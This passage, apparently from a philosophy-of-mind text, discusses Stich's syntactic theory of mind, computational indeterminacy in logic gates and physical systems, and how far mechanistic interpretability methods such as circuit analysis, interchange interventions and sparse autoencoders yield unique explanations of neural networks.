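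Stich could instead start from scratch and look for whatever structure best predicts how a subject's inner states lead from stimuli to movements. He would have to do this for the alien anyway, because no English sentences correspond to its states. Crane replies that we could then find syntax in a railway, which would be absurd. We could define a "well-formed train" as an engine with at least one carriage. A train counts as the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street because of its place in the timetable, whatever it looks like. The timetable gives the rules by which trains stop and start, and the passengers entering and leaving stations are the inputs and outputs.

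The timetable comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the effects of Anna's states depend on their parts, whereas adding a carriage to the 16.05 doesn't change where it goes. P triggers both "if P then Q" and "if P then R" because they share a part, and they lead to different conclusions because they differ in another part. Stich required an interesting set of causal interactions to match formal relations among formulas, and the timetable does not obviously meet that condition.

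Chemistry is a harder case. When solutions of silver nitrate and sodium chloride mix, the silver combines with the chloride, leaving the sodium and nitrate in solution. Many other pairs of salts exchange ions in the same way. The result depends systematically on the parts, but nobody thinks that salts have a grammar either. Stich could accept this and drop the word "syntax", since his laws would be just as useful under another name. But his theory would then explain only how the parts of inner states affect what those states cause, and not why the states belong to a mind.

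### When are two states the same?

To apply any syntactic law, we need to know when two states correspond to the same formula. Stich rejected physical similarity as the test because different brains might realise the same formula differently, and he wanted to avoid relying on similarity of content. He chose causal role instead, so two states are of the same type if they would interact in the same ways with stimuli, behaviour and other states. Aydede argues that this brings back the problem Stich was trying to avoid.

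The law about "if A then B" applies to every formula equally, so it cannot distinguish a state mapped to "it is raining" from one mapped to "Jupiter is large". To tell them apart we need more specific laws, such as a law that the state for "this is a cow" leads to the state for "this is an animal". For Mrs T, we need a law that the state for "someone was assassinated" leads to the state for "someone is dead". But when people asked her whether McKinley was dead, she said she did not know, so the law that would identify her state no longer holds for her. The law may once have held because she had a stored belief that assassinated people are dead, or because she had a special rule for that one inference, but by the end she had neither.

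Stich has a partial answer to this objection. The law that explains Mrs T's reply about Ohio requires only that the state she already has matches the "if" part of the conditional she has just heard, not that her state is of the same type as anyone else's. We could establish that match from the workings of her own brain. Laws of this general kind therefore still apply to her and to the alien, but they predict very little. We can use them to predict that she will draw a certain conclusion from a conditional, but not what she will do when she hears that there has been an assassination.

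Aydede also explains why the more specific laws are hard to find. They have to give each formula a role of its own, cover many people, and be more than temporary summaries of what people happen to think. Laws that meet one of these requirements tend to fail another. Ned Block, who defends the idea that roles fix meanings, pointed out that cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies. If we replace the nouns with letters, both statements have the same form, so they don't distinguish "cat" from "dog". Adding ordinary opinions would help, such as that tigers are dangerous or that stars are objects in the sky. But someone can think about tigers without fearing them, and some ancient Greeks reportedly took the stars to be holes through which a cosmic fire shone. If we keep adding opinions until every role is unique, we may end up with laws that apply to only one person.

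In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich distinguished two ways to decide whether mental states are of the same type. Under *skinny syntax*, two states are of the same type if they interact similarly with other inner states. *Fat syntax* also requires similar links to stimuli and behaviour, and Stich said he had always intended this version. Fat syntax helps with cats and dogs, because they look and sound different. But it covers only what reaches the senses and how the body moves, not the wider environment, so exact replicas always have the same fat syntax, including the two men with the aluminium and molybdenum pots.

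Aydede doubts that links to stimuli help determine the type of most beliefs. No particular pattern of light or sound is linked to the belief that a president is doing badly. A newspaper headline may produce the belief in one reader but not another, depending on what else they believe. So we again need to know about a person's other states to say what type this one belongs to.

Fat syntax also separates people whom we would like to group together. Stich gave the example of Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear. Both Keller and Stich would have believed that there was a fat cat in the room if someone they trusted had told them so. But many sights and sounds would have led only Stich to believe this, so by his own standard their states differ radically in fat syntax. People who reason well and people who reason badly can differ even in skinny syntax. Stich offered these cases to show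 that narrow content draws too few distinctions for a computational psychology. They also show that laws about particular fat-syntactic states would often exclude the unusual subjects he had hoped to include.

Stich tried to avoid this by asking for "basically the same" causal pattern, but someone still has to judge how much similarity is enough. In everyday psychology, on his account, that judgement compares a subject with whoever is describing it. A syntactic theorist can instead compare two aliens with each other and find that their states are of the same type, even if neither alien is like her. Fixing types by causal role therefore makes them depend much less on the observer, though they still depend on similarity.

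How much this matters may vary with the kind of process. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that one job of content is to let us classify states independently of their relations to one another and to things outside the mind. In his view, content is needed for reasoning in which almost any of a person's beliefs could be relevant, but it doesn't do this job in highly encapsulated processes, which draw on a narrow range of information. Edge detection in vision is plausibly one such process. If he is right, a syntactic theory suits a frog's snap at a small dark object much better than it suits a detective's suspicion about who committed a crime.

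### Networks without evident sentences

Mapping states to formulas is easiest if the states have parts that recur, as the words of a sentence do. A neural network's weights and activations are numbers, and none of them looks like a formula. Such networks are central to *connectionism*, which explains mental processes by the interaction of many simple units. In a note to his essay on fat syntax, Stich acknowledged that his theory fits connectionism badly.

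Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that some networks contain no beliefs either. They said that common sense treats beliefs as *propositionally modular*, meaning that beliefs are separate states with contents, and each can have effects without the others. Suppose Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to read her email and to talk to her assistant, and either would be enough. When she goes, we assume that she may have gone for only one of these reasons.

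Ramsey and his co-authors trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored what it had learned across its weights as a whole, and the same weights took part in many answers, so it made little sense to ask which stored belief had produced a given answer. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, and its weights differed throughout from those of the first. Both networks had learned that dogs have fur, but they could find no obvious shared feature that reflected this. They concluded that if human memory works in the same way, beliefs in the ordinary sense do not exist.

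One reply is that the beliefs are in the activations, which do differ from sentence to sentence. But activations are temporary, and Alice doesn't stop believing that her assistant is in the office when she thinks about lunch. A more promising reply is that common sense may not require each belief to be stored in a separate place. There could be a clear answer to whether Alice would still have gone if her assistant had been away, even if a network stored her beliefs together. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan adds that a science can fail to support our ordinary picture of things without showing it to be false. For example, quantum physics doesn't use the concepts of tables and chairs, but that doesn't show that tables and chairs don't exist.

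It is also unclear how many networks resemble the one with 16 sentences. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich said the argument concerned certain sorts of connectionist model. Researchers could alter one disc at a time in the Othello network, which suggests that it had fairly separate states for separate squares. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome had more mixed results. Researchers therefore need to check each network to find out whether it has states that act separately.

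The syntactic theory requires such states as much as common sense does, because it maps them to formulas. Even where they exist, formulas may not be the best way to describe them. The activations for an Othello board might work more like a map than a list of sentences, in that changing one square leaves the others unchanged.

Engineers can always describe a network without mentioning content, by listing its weights and the arithmetic it performs. In principle this lets them predict every output, but it does not give them the laws that Stich wanted. The two small networks had different weights and gave the same answers to the 16 sentences, so a law covering both would have to group different sets of weights together. If we grouped the networks by their inputs and outputs, the law would describe only their behaviour, not their inner states.

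## Is it determinate what a system computes?

A pocket calculator and a mechanical adding machine have no parts in common, but both compute addition. If we described minds by the functions they compute, we could group together networks with different weights, or an alien and a human, without deciding what their states are about. But this would avoid indeterminacy only if the facts about a system settled which function it computes. *Computational indeterminacy* occurs when one physical system counts equally well as computing several different functions. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir 2026) adds that in such cases there is no fact about which function the system is computing.

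### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate, G, with two inputs and one output. Each carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high counts as true | If low counts as true |
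|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high voltage counts as true, G computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. If low voltage counts as true, the same gate computes "or", because the output is true when at least one input is. Both descriptions fit every voltage, so we cannot choose between them by measuring the gate. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

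Fresco and his co-authors define a system's *grounding function* as a list of its physical inputs with the physical outputs they produce. The first three columns of the table give G's. We turn this list into a *labelling* by consistently replacing the physical quantities with labels. If we label high voltage 1 and low voltage 0, we get

(0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,1),

where the last number in each group is the output. If we swap the labels, we get

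(0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1).

These are different functions, since for the inputs 0 and 1 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A system is *multiply specifiable* if its grounding function has at least two labellings that use the same labels but yield different functions. We can't choose the grounding function itself freely, because it is a hypothesis about how the system behaves, and measurements can refute it.

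Some gates compute the same function even if we swap the labels on their voltages. An inverter outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. It computes negation under either labeling, because it always turns each label into the other. Functions that stay the same when the labels are swapped are called *self-dual*. Majority vote among three inputs is also self-dual, because the output always has the label that at least two of the inputs share.

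Self-dual functions are rare, however. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, report that the problem arises for 12 of the 16 possible gates with two inputs. According to a theorem that Fresco and colleagues cite, the share of functions with n inputs that are self-dual is

1 / 2^(2^(n-1)),

which is one in four for two inputs, one in 16 for three and one in 65,536 for five. A system therefore doesn't escape by being large. But the theorem counts all possible functions equally, and neither engineers nor evolution choose functions at random, so it doesn't tell us how many real devices are affected.

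Even what an inverter computes is determinate only if we use the same labels for its input and output. If high voltage counted as true at the input and low voltage counted as true at the output, the inverter would copy the truth value of its input. We can easily rule out such a labelling when the input and output are both voltages. It is harder to rule out when a system takes in light and produces movement, because light and movement are different quantities.

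The problem also arises for arithmetic. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, consider a device whose output is the sum of its inputs, so that 1 and 2 give 3. If we take each number x to stand for 2^x, the device has received 2 and 4 and produced 8, which is their product. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths by laying them end to end, but the marks are spaced so that she reads off a product.

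### Where do we draw the line between high and low?

G's voltages fall into two groups with a gap between them. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a device with three voltage levels instead: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it as an ordinary two-valued gate, we have to group the medium voltages with either the low or the high ones.

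| Inputs, in either order | Output | Medium grouped with low | Medium grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device computes "and" on the first grouping and "or" on the second. In both columns the higher voltages count as 1, so we have only moved the line between 0 and 1, without swapping the labels. If we left the voltages in three groups, the device would compute a function with three values.

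Shagrir shows that such devices can make up larger machines. One pair of them adds two binary digits on one grouping, but on the other it consists of two "or" gates and doesn't add. He also describes a device that computes "and" on both groupings. When both inputs are medium, it turns two 0s into a 0 on one grouping and two 1s into a 1 on the other. So even if we know which function a system computes, we may not know which step of it the system is carrying out.

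Gualtiero Piccinini, who regards computing systems as a special kind of mechanism, argued in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020) that only the grouping of states raises a real problem. In his view, swapping labels changes how an observer describes a system but not how it works or what it can do. He is right about G's workings, since under any labels a single low input makes G's output low, but a single high input doesn't make it high. The choice between "and" and "or" concerns only whether we call the low voltage "false" or "true".

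Others think the labels matter because they affect what a computation explains. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines connecting one gate to two pressure sensors and a robotic arm in two ways. The gate's output is low only if both inputs are low. In the first set-up, a touched sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves if something touches either sensor. In the second, a touched sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only if something touches both. We would naturally explain the first arm's movements by saying the gate computes "or", and the second arm's by saying it computes "and". A theory that treats these as the same computation leaves out part of the explanation.

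### Looking at the device or at its surroundings

Joe Dewhurst proposed in 2018 that we identify a computation by the physical properties of the device, such as its voltages. On this view, G's voltage table settles what it computes, whether we use it for "and" or "or". But Fresco and colleagues point out that a gate working between 0 and 10 volts and one working between 50 and 100 volts would then compute different functions, even if engineers used both for "and". Dewhurst accepted that his view, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. That would remove the main reason for describing an alien by its computations, which is that it might share them with us despite having a different chemistry.

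Fresco and Miłkowski suggest a less drastic version. They count two devices as equivalent if they distinguish the same number of types of state, have the same number of processing units and relate inputs to outputs in the same pattern. An electrical gate can then be equivalent to one that runs on water pressure. They acknowledge that this may still leave open whether the gates compute "and" or "or".

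*Computational Individuation* presents a more radical objection to ignoring the labels. In a system with gates for "and", "or" and negation, swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns every "and" into an "or" and every "or" into an "and" but leaves negation the same, so the overall structure does not change. If a digit is nothing more than its place in this structure, then 0 and 1 have the same place. The paper concludes that there would be only one binary digit, which is absurd. But a structure can require two digits without determining which of them is 1, just as a plain stick has two ends even though nothing about its shape makes one of them the first.

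Another approach is to look at what surrounds the device. Fresco and his co-authors discuss a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions by responding to an approaching object's apparent size and speed. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues investigated whether it adds these quantities or multiplies them. They found evidence that the neuron's branches compress the inputs roughly as logarithms do, that the resulting signals then add up, and that the part that triggers firing approximately reverses the compression. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. The part in the middle could serve for either operation on its own. The parts before and after it give us a reason to say that it multiplies when the locust avoids a collision, though another circuit might use the same part for addition.

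This approach works only if we know what the surrounding parts do. If we describe them by the functions they compute, the same problem arises for them. Fresco and his co-authors accept that researchers may sometimes establish only a relative result, for example that one part multiplies if another takes logarithms.

We could stop the regress by looking beyond the system. Shagrir mentions that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to facts about the environment. Suppose an animal contains Shagrir's three-level device, with one input from its ears and one from its nose. The animal stays silent when the output is low, calls softly when it is medium and calls loudly when it is high. If the device evolved because companions fled from loud calls and ignored soft ones, we have reason to group medium with low, so the device computes "and". If it evolved because they fled from both kinds of call, it computes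 "or", even though the animal's body could be the same in both cases.

This is a good answer for a system with a clear task, but it has the same difficulties as function-based theories of content. A chance duplicate of the animal, like Davidson's Swampman, would have no task to determine what its device computes. And if companions used soft calls for one purpose and loud calls for another, the device might have evolved for both tasks.

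### Does computation depend on content?

Shagrir himself argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that what a system computes depends at least partly on what its states represent. He reasons that one physical system can match several formal structures at once, and that we may count different ones in different contexts when we classify it as a computer. Something has to determine which structure counts, and he thinks content at least partly does so. If the medium and high voltages in the animal's device both represent danger, for instance, they belong together and the device computes "or".

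The last step is the most disputed, because the animal's evolutionary history might determine the grouping without any mention of representation. If Shagrir is right, however, our explanation may be circular. We turned to Fido's computations because we couldn't tell whether his state was about squirrels or furrels. If we have to know what the state is about before we can say what he computes, we can't use his computations to settle what it is about.

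Shagrir raises a version of this problem for Frances Egan. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan holds that computational structures are real, but the everyday contents we assign to them are a *gloss*, a way of describing the system that helps explain what it does. Shagrir argues that if these contents determine which function a system computes, then computation is partly a gloss too.

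Shagrir avoids the circle because he doubts that computation explains content. A state's content could instead depend on its causes or on what evolution selected it for, and the content could then help to determine the computation. The circle is a problem for people who want to explain content by computation, or who want to describe a mind's computations instead of its content.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that the facts distinguishing the two robotic arms are causal. The gate receives different voltages in the two set-ups, and its internal organisation determines how it responds to them. These facts may make it natural to describe the voltages as representing pressure, but that description doesn't explain the arms' movement. She argues that the gate's computational description is determinate once we have specified how the gate behaves under each input.

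She is right that an engineer could use a voltmeter to discover how the sensors and the arm work without deciding what anything represents. But these causal facts permit two descriptions. In the first set-up, the arm moves if something touches the left sensor *or* the right one. We could equally say that it stays still if the left sensor is untouched *and* the right one is too. To choose "or", we have to count touching and moving as true, rather than their absence. Shagrir also needs a reason for this choice, because even if high voltage represents pressure and low voltage represents no pressure, either could count as true. Perhaps the best reason is that the sensors are there to detect pressure, but that is a fact about their purpose.

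### Could we accept the indeterminacy?

Fresco and colleagues don't think the indeterminacy has to be eliminated. They speculate that a brain with limited resources might even exploit it, by connecting one group of neurons to several others that each make use of a different function. Curtis-Trudel argues that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed scheme of labels, and that this is enough for computational explanation. On this view, asking what G computes without specifying the labels is like asking for a temperature without specifying the scale.

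One way to accept the indeterminacy is to say that G computes both functions, in which case "G computes 'and'" and "G computes 'or'" are both true and nothing is left unsettled. Another is to say that G computes one of them only relative to our labels. The choice matters little for a gate, but we can't treat belief in the first way. If we swapped "true" and "false" throughout a woman's beliefs, she would count as rejecting everything she accepts, so an interpreter has to choose between the two descriptions.

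### Does a rock compute everything?

Putnam and Searle made a much stronger claim, which Shagrir summarises as the view that almost every physical system implements every automaton. An automaton is an abstract machine that passes from state to state according to fixed rules. Searle argued, for example, that the wall behind him was running the word-processing program WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

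Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, numbered 1 to 4. If we define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", the rock goes from A to B to A to B, just as the automaton does. A similar definition would match the rock to any other sequence of four states. If such a match were enough for the rock to count as computing, we would learn nothing about a mind from a description of its computations, because every mind and every rock would compute the same things.

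Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that computing requires the right causal structure. A system's states have to lead to one another reliably, even in circumstances that never arise, and the separate parts of a complex computation have to correspond to separate parts of the system. A and B are defined only by what the rock happened to do, which gives us no reason to think that the rock would have gone from A to B if it had started in state 3 on a colder day.

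G meets Chalmers's requirements, since its output would have been high if both inputs had been high, even if they never were. Shagrir's three-level device also meets them on both groupings. Chalmers's reply therefore rules out Searle's wall but not the milder indeterminacy. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that he admits this and is not alarmed that some systems perform more than one computation.

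Appealing to naturalness gives roughly the same result. "State 1 or state 3" is a contrived grouping, like "grue". But "at least 4 volts" and "at least 7 volts" are equally natural, so we can't use naturalness to decide how to classify medium voltages.

### Designed chips and trained networks

When engineers design a chip, they decide what its voltages stand for. If they count high voltage as 1, a certain circuit adds binary numbers, and a programmer who took low voltage to be 1 would misread the chip. Its arithmetic is therefore settled, but by convention and not by its physical properties alone. According to Fresco and colleagues, Daniel Dennett observed in 1978 that the designer's choice even determines whether a change in temperature counts as an input to an artefact or as interference, and that a brain has no designer to ask.

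A trained neural network falls between the two cases. By convention, a certain pattern of voltages on the chip represents the number 0.4, and the chip multiplies that number by a weight. But training determined the weight, and nobody decided which *algorithm*, or step-by-step procedure, the network's multiplications and additions would carry out.

Suppose one unit's activation is sometimes near 0, sometimes near 0.5 and sometimes near 1. To describe the algorithm, we may need to know whether 0.5 should be grouped with 0, grouped with 1 or treated as a third value. The same question arose about the medium voltages. The chip's designers decided how voltages represent 0.5, but that decision doesn't answer the question here, and they couldn't answer it now by issuing a rule. If later units respond to 0.5 just as they respond to 1, that is a good reason to group the two.

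It can also be unclear whether a network is adding or multiplying. At its last step, a language model turns its scores for each possible next word into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Adding about 0.7 to a word's score therefore doubles its odds. As with the locust, we have a reason to describe the addition as a multiplication because we know what a later step does with the result. In earlier layers, researchers often don't know what later steps do with a number, so they lack this reason.

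Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that there is at least as much indeterminacy about algorithms as about functions, because more than one algorithm can compute the same function. For example, a network that picks the larger of two numbers might subtract one from the other and check whether the result is positive, or compare each number with a series of thresholds. Unlike with G, researchers can look for more evidence about which method the network uses. They can check whether any activations track the difference between the two numbers, and whether changing those activations changes the answer. The engineers who built the network would have to do the same experiments, because knowing how the chip does arithmetic isn't enough to work out which method the network learned.

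## Do experiments find a single explanation of a neural network?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to discover which algorithm a trained neural network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. They often write about "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. In a small enough network, they can check whether there is only one by listing every candidate explanation of a certain kind and counting how many pass the field's own tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that compute simple logical functions and found that almost none had only one explanation.

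### Counting explanations of exclusive-or

The main example is a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two layers of three units each and one output. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "at least one input is true, and not both" or "it is false that both inputs are true or neither is". To explain the network, researchers have to identify which algorithm it uses and where each step takes place.

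One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A *circuit* is a part of the network that includes at least one path from the inputs to the output. Its *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the whole network. Once researchers have a circuit with no error, they look for a logic gate that fits each unit's activations.

The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm includes the step "not both". For two true inputs this step is false, so the output is false. If we replace the step's value with the one it has when only one input is true, the output becomes true. If a unit in the network carries out this step, copying its activation from the run with one true input into the run with two should also change the network's output to true. *Interchange accuracy* is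 the share of all pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm still agree after such a swap.

Each strategy could fail to give a unique answer in two ways, and the XOR network failed in all four.

| Question | Answers that passed the test perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the units in a given circuit compute? | 535.8 readings per circuit, on average |
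| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where does the network carry out the algorithm? | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

The first strategy alone gave 45,543 explanations.

### How different are the rivals?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is reasonable, but it counts some explanations as incompatible when they differ only slightly. Their appendix describes a second XOR network in enough detail to show how its incompatible explanations differ.

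They tried 56 formulas on this network, and four fit perfectly. Two of the four were the ways of building XOR described above, and both fit the same two units. One of these units computes "not both" if a high activation counts as true, and "both" if a low activation does. The two formulas therefore differ only as the two descriptions of gate G did.

Other rival explanations depend on where we draw the line between high and low activation. One unit's activation is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. If we draw the line at about 0, the unit computes "not both". If we draw it at 0.32, the unit computes "neither". Shagrir invented a device with three voltage levels to make this point, and this unit developed three similar levels through ordinary training.

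A third kind of disagreement is about cases that never arise. In one reading of a circuit, the first layer has a unit P for "not both" and a unit Q for "neither", and the second layer has units R and S.

| True inputs | P: not both | Q: neither | R: if P then Q | S: P or Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | true | true | false |
| One | true | false | false | true | true |
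| Both | false | false | true | false | false |

The output unit could compute "not R" or "S and not R". Both give the right answer in every row. They differ only when R and S are both false, and no input produces that combination. The test for readings allows both because it uses only activations that occur on real inputs.

The test underdetermines which of these two readings is right, but we could settle that by forcing R and S to be false and looking at the output. This assumes that what a unit would do in a state it never reaches is relevant to what it computes, as Chalmers's reply about the rock requires. No such experiment settles where to draw the line between high and low, although the way later units use the activation may favour one choice. The large totals in the study therefore overstate how much the explanations disagree, and they include both disagreements that we could resolve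 and some that we perhaps could not.

### Larger networks and stricter tests

Larger networks tended to have more explanations when Méloux and colleagues varied the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five. Among the networks with at least one explanation, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The counts of readings are lower limits, since the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading.

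Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. When the same units had to compute up to six gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of tasks rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. This result gives the most reason to hope that a large language model has a single explanation, because such a model uses the same units for a vast number of tasks. But a language model also has far more units, and nobody knows which effect is stronger at that scale.

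Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers alone, and any working circuit in the earlier layers could feed into any of these. This is evidence that several circuits can exist in a network trained on a more realistic task than XOR, though it does not show that they carry out different algorithms.

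Preferring the simplest explanation still left several, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more unit. They suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts that an explanation leaves out, or to check each explanation in several independent ways. Alternatively, we could stop requiring a single explanation. Any explanation that lets an engineer predict or control a network may be enough for her purposes, but someone who wants to know what the network represents needs more.

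### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The XOR tests assigned each step of an algorithm to whole units. In larger networks, information usually spreads over many units, so researchers translate the activations into new coordinates, swap values there, and translate the result back. This leaves open how complicated the translation may be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, if there is no limit on how complex the mapping between them can be. Their proof makes four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. In each layer, some pattern of activations must lead to each possible output. And the network must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right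 order.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough translation can therefore recover the inputs we have combined, compute what the algorithm would output, and set the activations to produce that output. This resembles the claim that a rock computes everything, but Chalmers's requirement of the right causal structure does not rule out this kind of match as easily, because the match also holds when we intervene on the network.

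The same researchers ran an experiment with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model continues with "Juana". One algorithm for this task checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The researchers fitted this algorithm to language models from the Pythia family, using a second neural network as the translation. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

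A powerful translation can make an untrained network seem to run the algorithm, because much of the computation happens in the translation. In the same way, an interpreter who knows the answers could make a parrot seem to know them. When the translation had to be linear, with each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones, the algorithm came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

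The match also broke down when the researchers fitted a translation using one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned translation will work on new inputs.

### Explanations that work on new cases

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this failure in their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm we can match to it in this way, because the match does let us control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation helps us predict what the system will do next, and we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen.

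They give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the two pairs are alike. They are alike if both pairs match or neither does. We might suppose that she first judges whether the shapes match, then whether the faces match, and then compares her two answers. If so, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If she fails, we have reason to think she had no general idea of sameness, even if our explanation fitted everything she did with faces.

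This standard excludes many contrived explanations, but it can leave more than one simple explanation. Suppose a network gives the answers we would expect from this algorithm except for one pair of different shapes, which it treats as matching. We could say that the network judges sameness and makes one mistake, or that it perfectly computes a slightly different relation. Geiger and colleagues think that, strictly speaking, it implements the second algorithm. They suggest that the first may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

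This is the choice between plus and quus again, with a trained network in place of a person. Their suggestion helps because we can look for whether anything in the system responds to the odd answer as a mistake. If nothing does, the appeal to prediction is weaker, since the second algorithm predicts this network's behaviour better. One could still prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler, but Kripke and Lewis disagree about whether simplicity helps to make an interpretation correct.

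### Linear translations can mislead too

If complicated translations are the problem, we could allow only linear ones, as much research on language models already does. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment about grammar to argue that this restriction is not enough.

Suppose one direction in a model's activations, n, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Negative values lead to "is" and positive values to "are". Now add a unit, g, that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. We can give the two sentences the following values.

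| Sentence | g | n | g + n | g - n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | -2 | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | -1 | 1 | 3 |

If we use g + n and g - n as coordinates, we can copy the sum from the second sentence into the first and leave the difference unchanged. The man's sentence then has a sum of 1 and a difference of -1, so g is 0 and n is 1, and the model continues with "are". The model ignores the gender unit completely. Its output changed because the swap mixed that unit with a direction that the model does use. From the swap alone, we would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

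The researchers call such a combination a *parasite feature*, and they found a plausible case in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and the model might do the same. The researchers found two dimensions in which copying the "carry" value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries over, changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as expected if the model carries the one. But when they removed those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also use the difference between sums that carry and sums that do not to change answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

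Networks can sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove, so the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive. Together, though, the results are good evidence that the model does not carry the one where the swap seemed to show it did. They also show that further tests can expose some false explanations. *Parasite Features* compares the carry case with genuine subject-verb agreement, where the direction that separates singular from plural subjects is closely related to the one that changes the verb. In the carry case, the corresponding directions were at right angles.

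Similarly, to read beliefs from a network's activations, we need to know that the network itself uses the information we edited, even if it behaves as expected after the edit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show where the network encodes each of the algorithm's variables.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

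The methods described so far require researchers to guess what they are looking for, but a *sparse autoencoder* finds features without such a guess. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers name it by looking at what makes it active. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude came from such a dictionary.

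If the entries were the model's own concepts, we would expect to find nearly the same ones each time we trained an autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only their random starting weights. Two dictionaries for one part of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, had only 30% of their entries in common. They found the same instability in several layers of three language models. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type that many researchers preferred.

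Patrick Leask and colleagues raised a related doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones had missed, so no dictionary was clearly complete. The entries also weren't basic. When the researchers applied another autoencoder to a dictionary's entries, it split the entry for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

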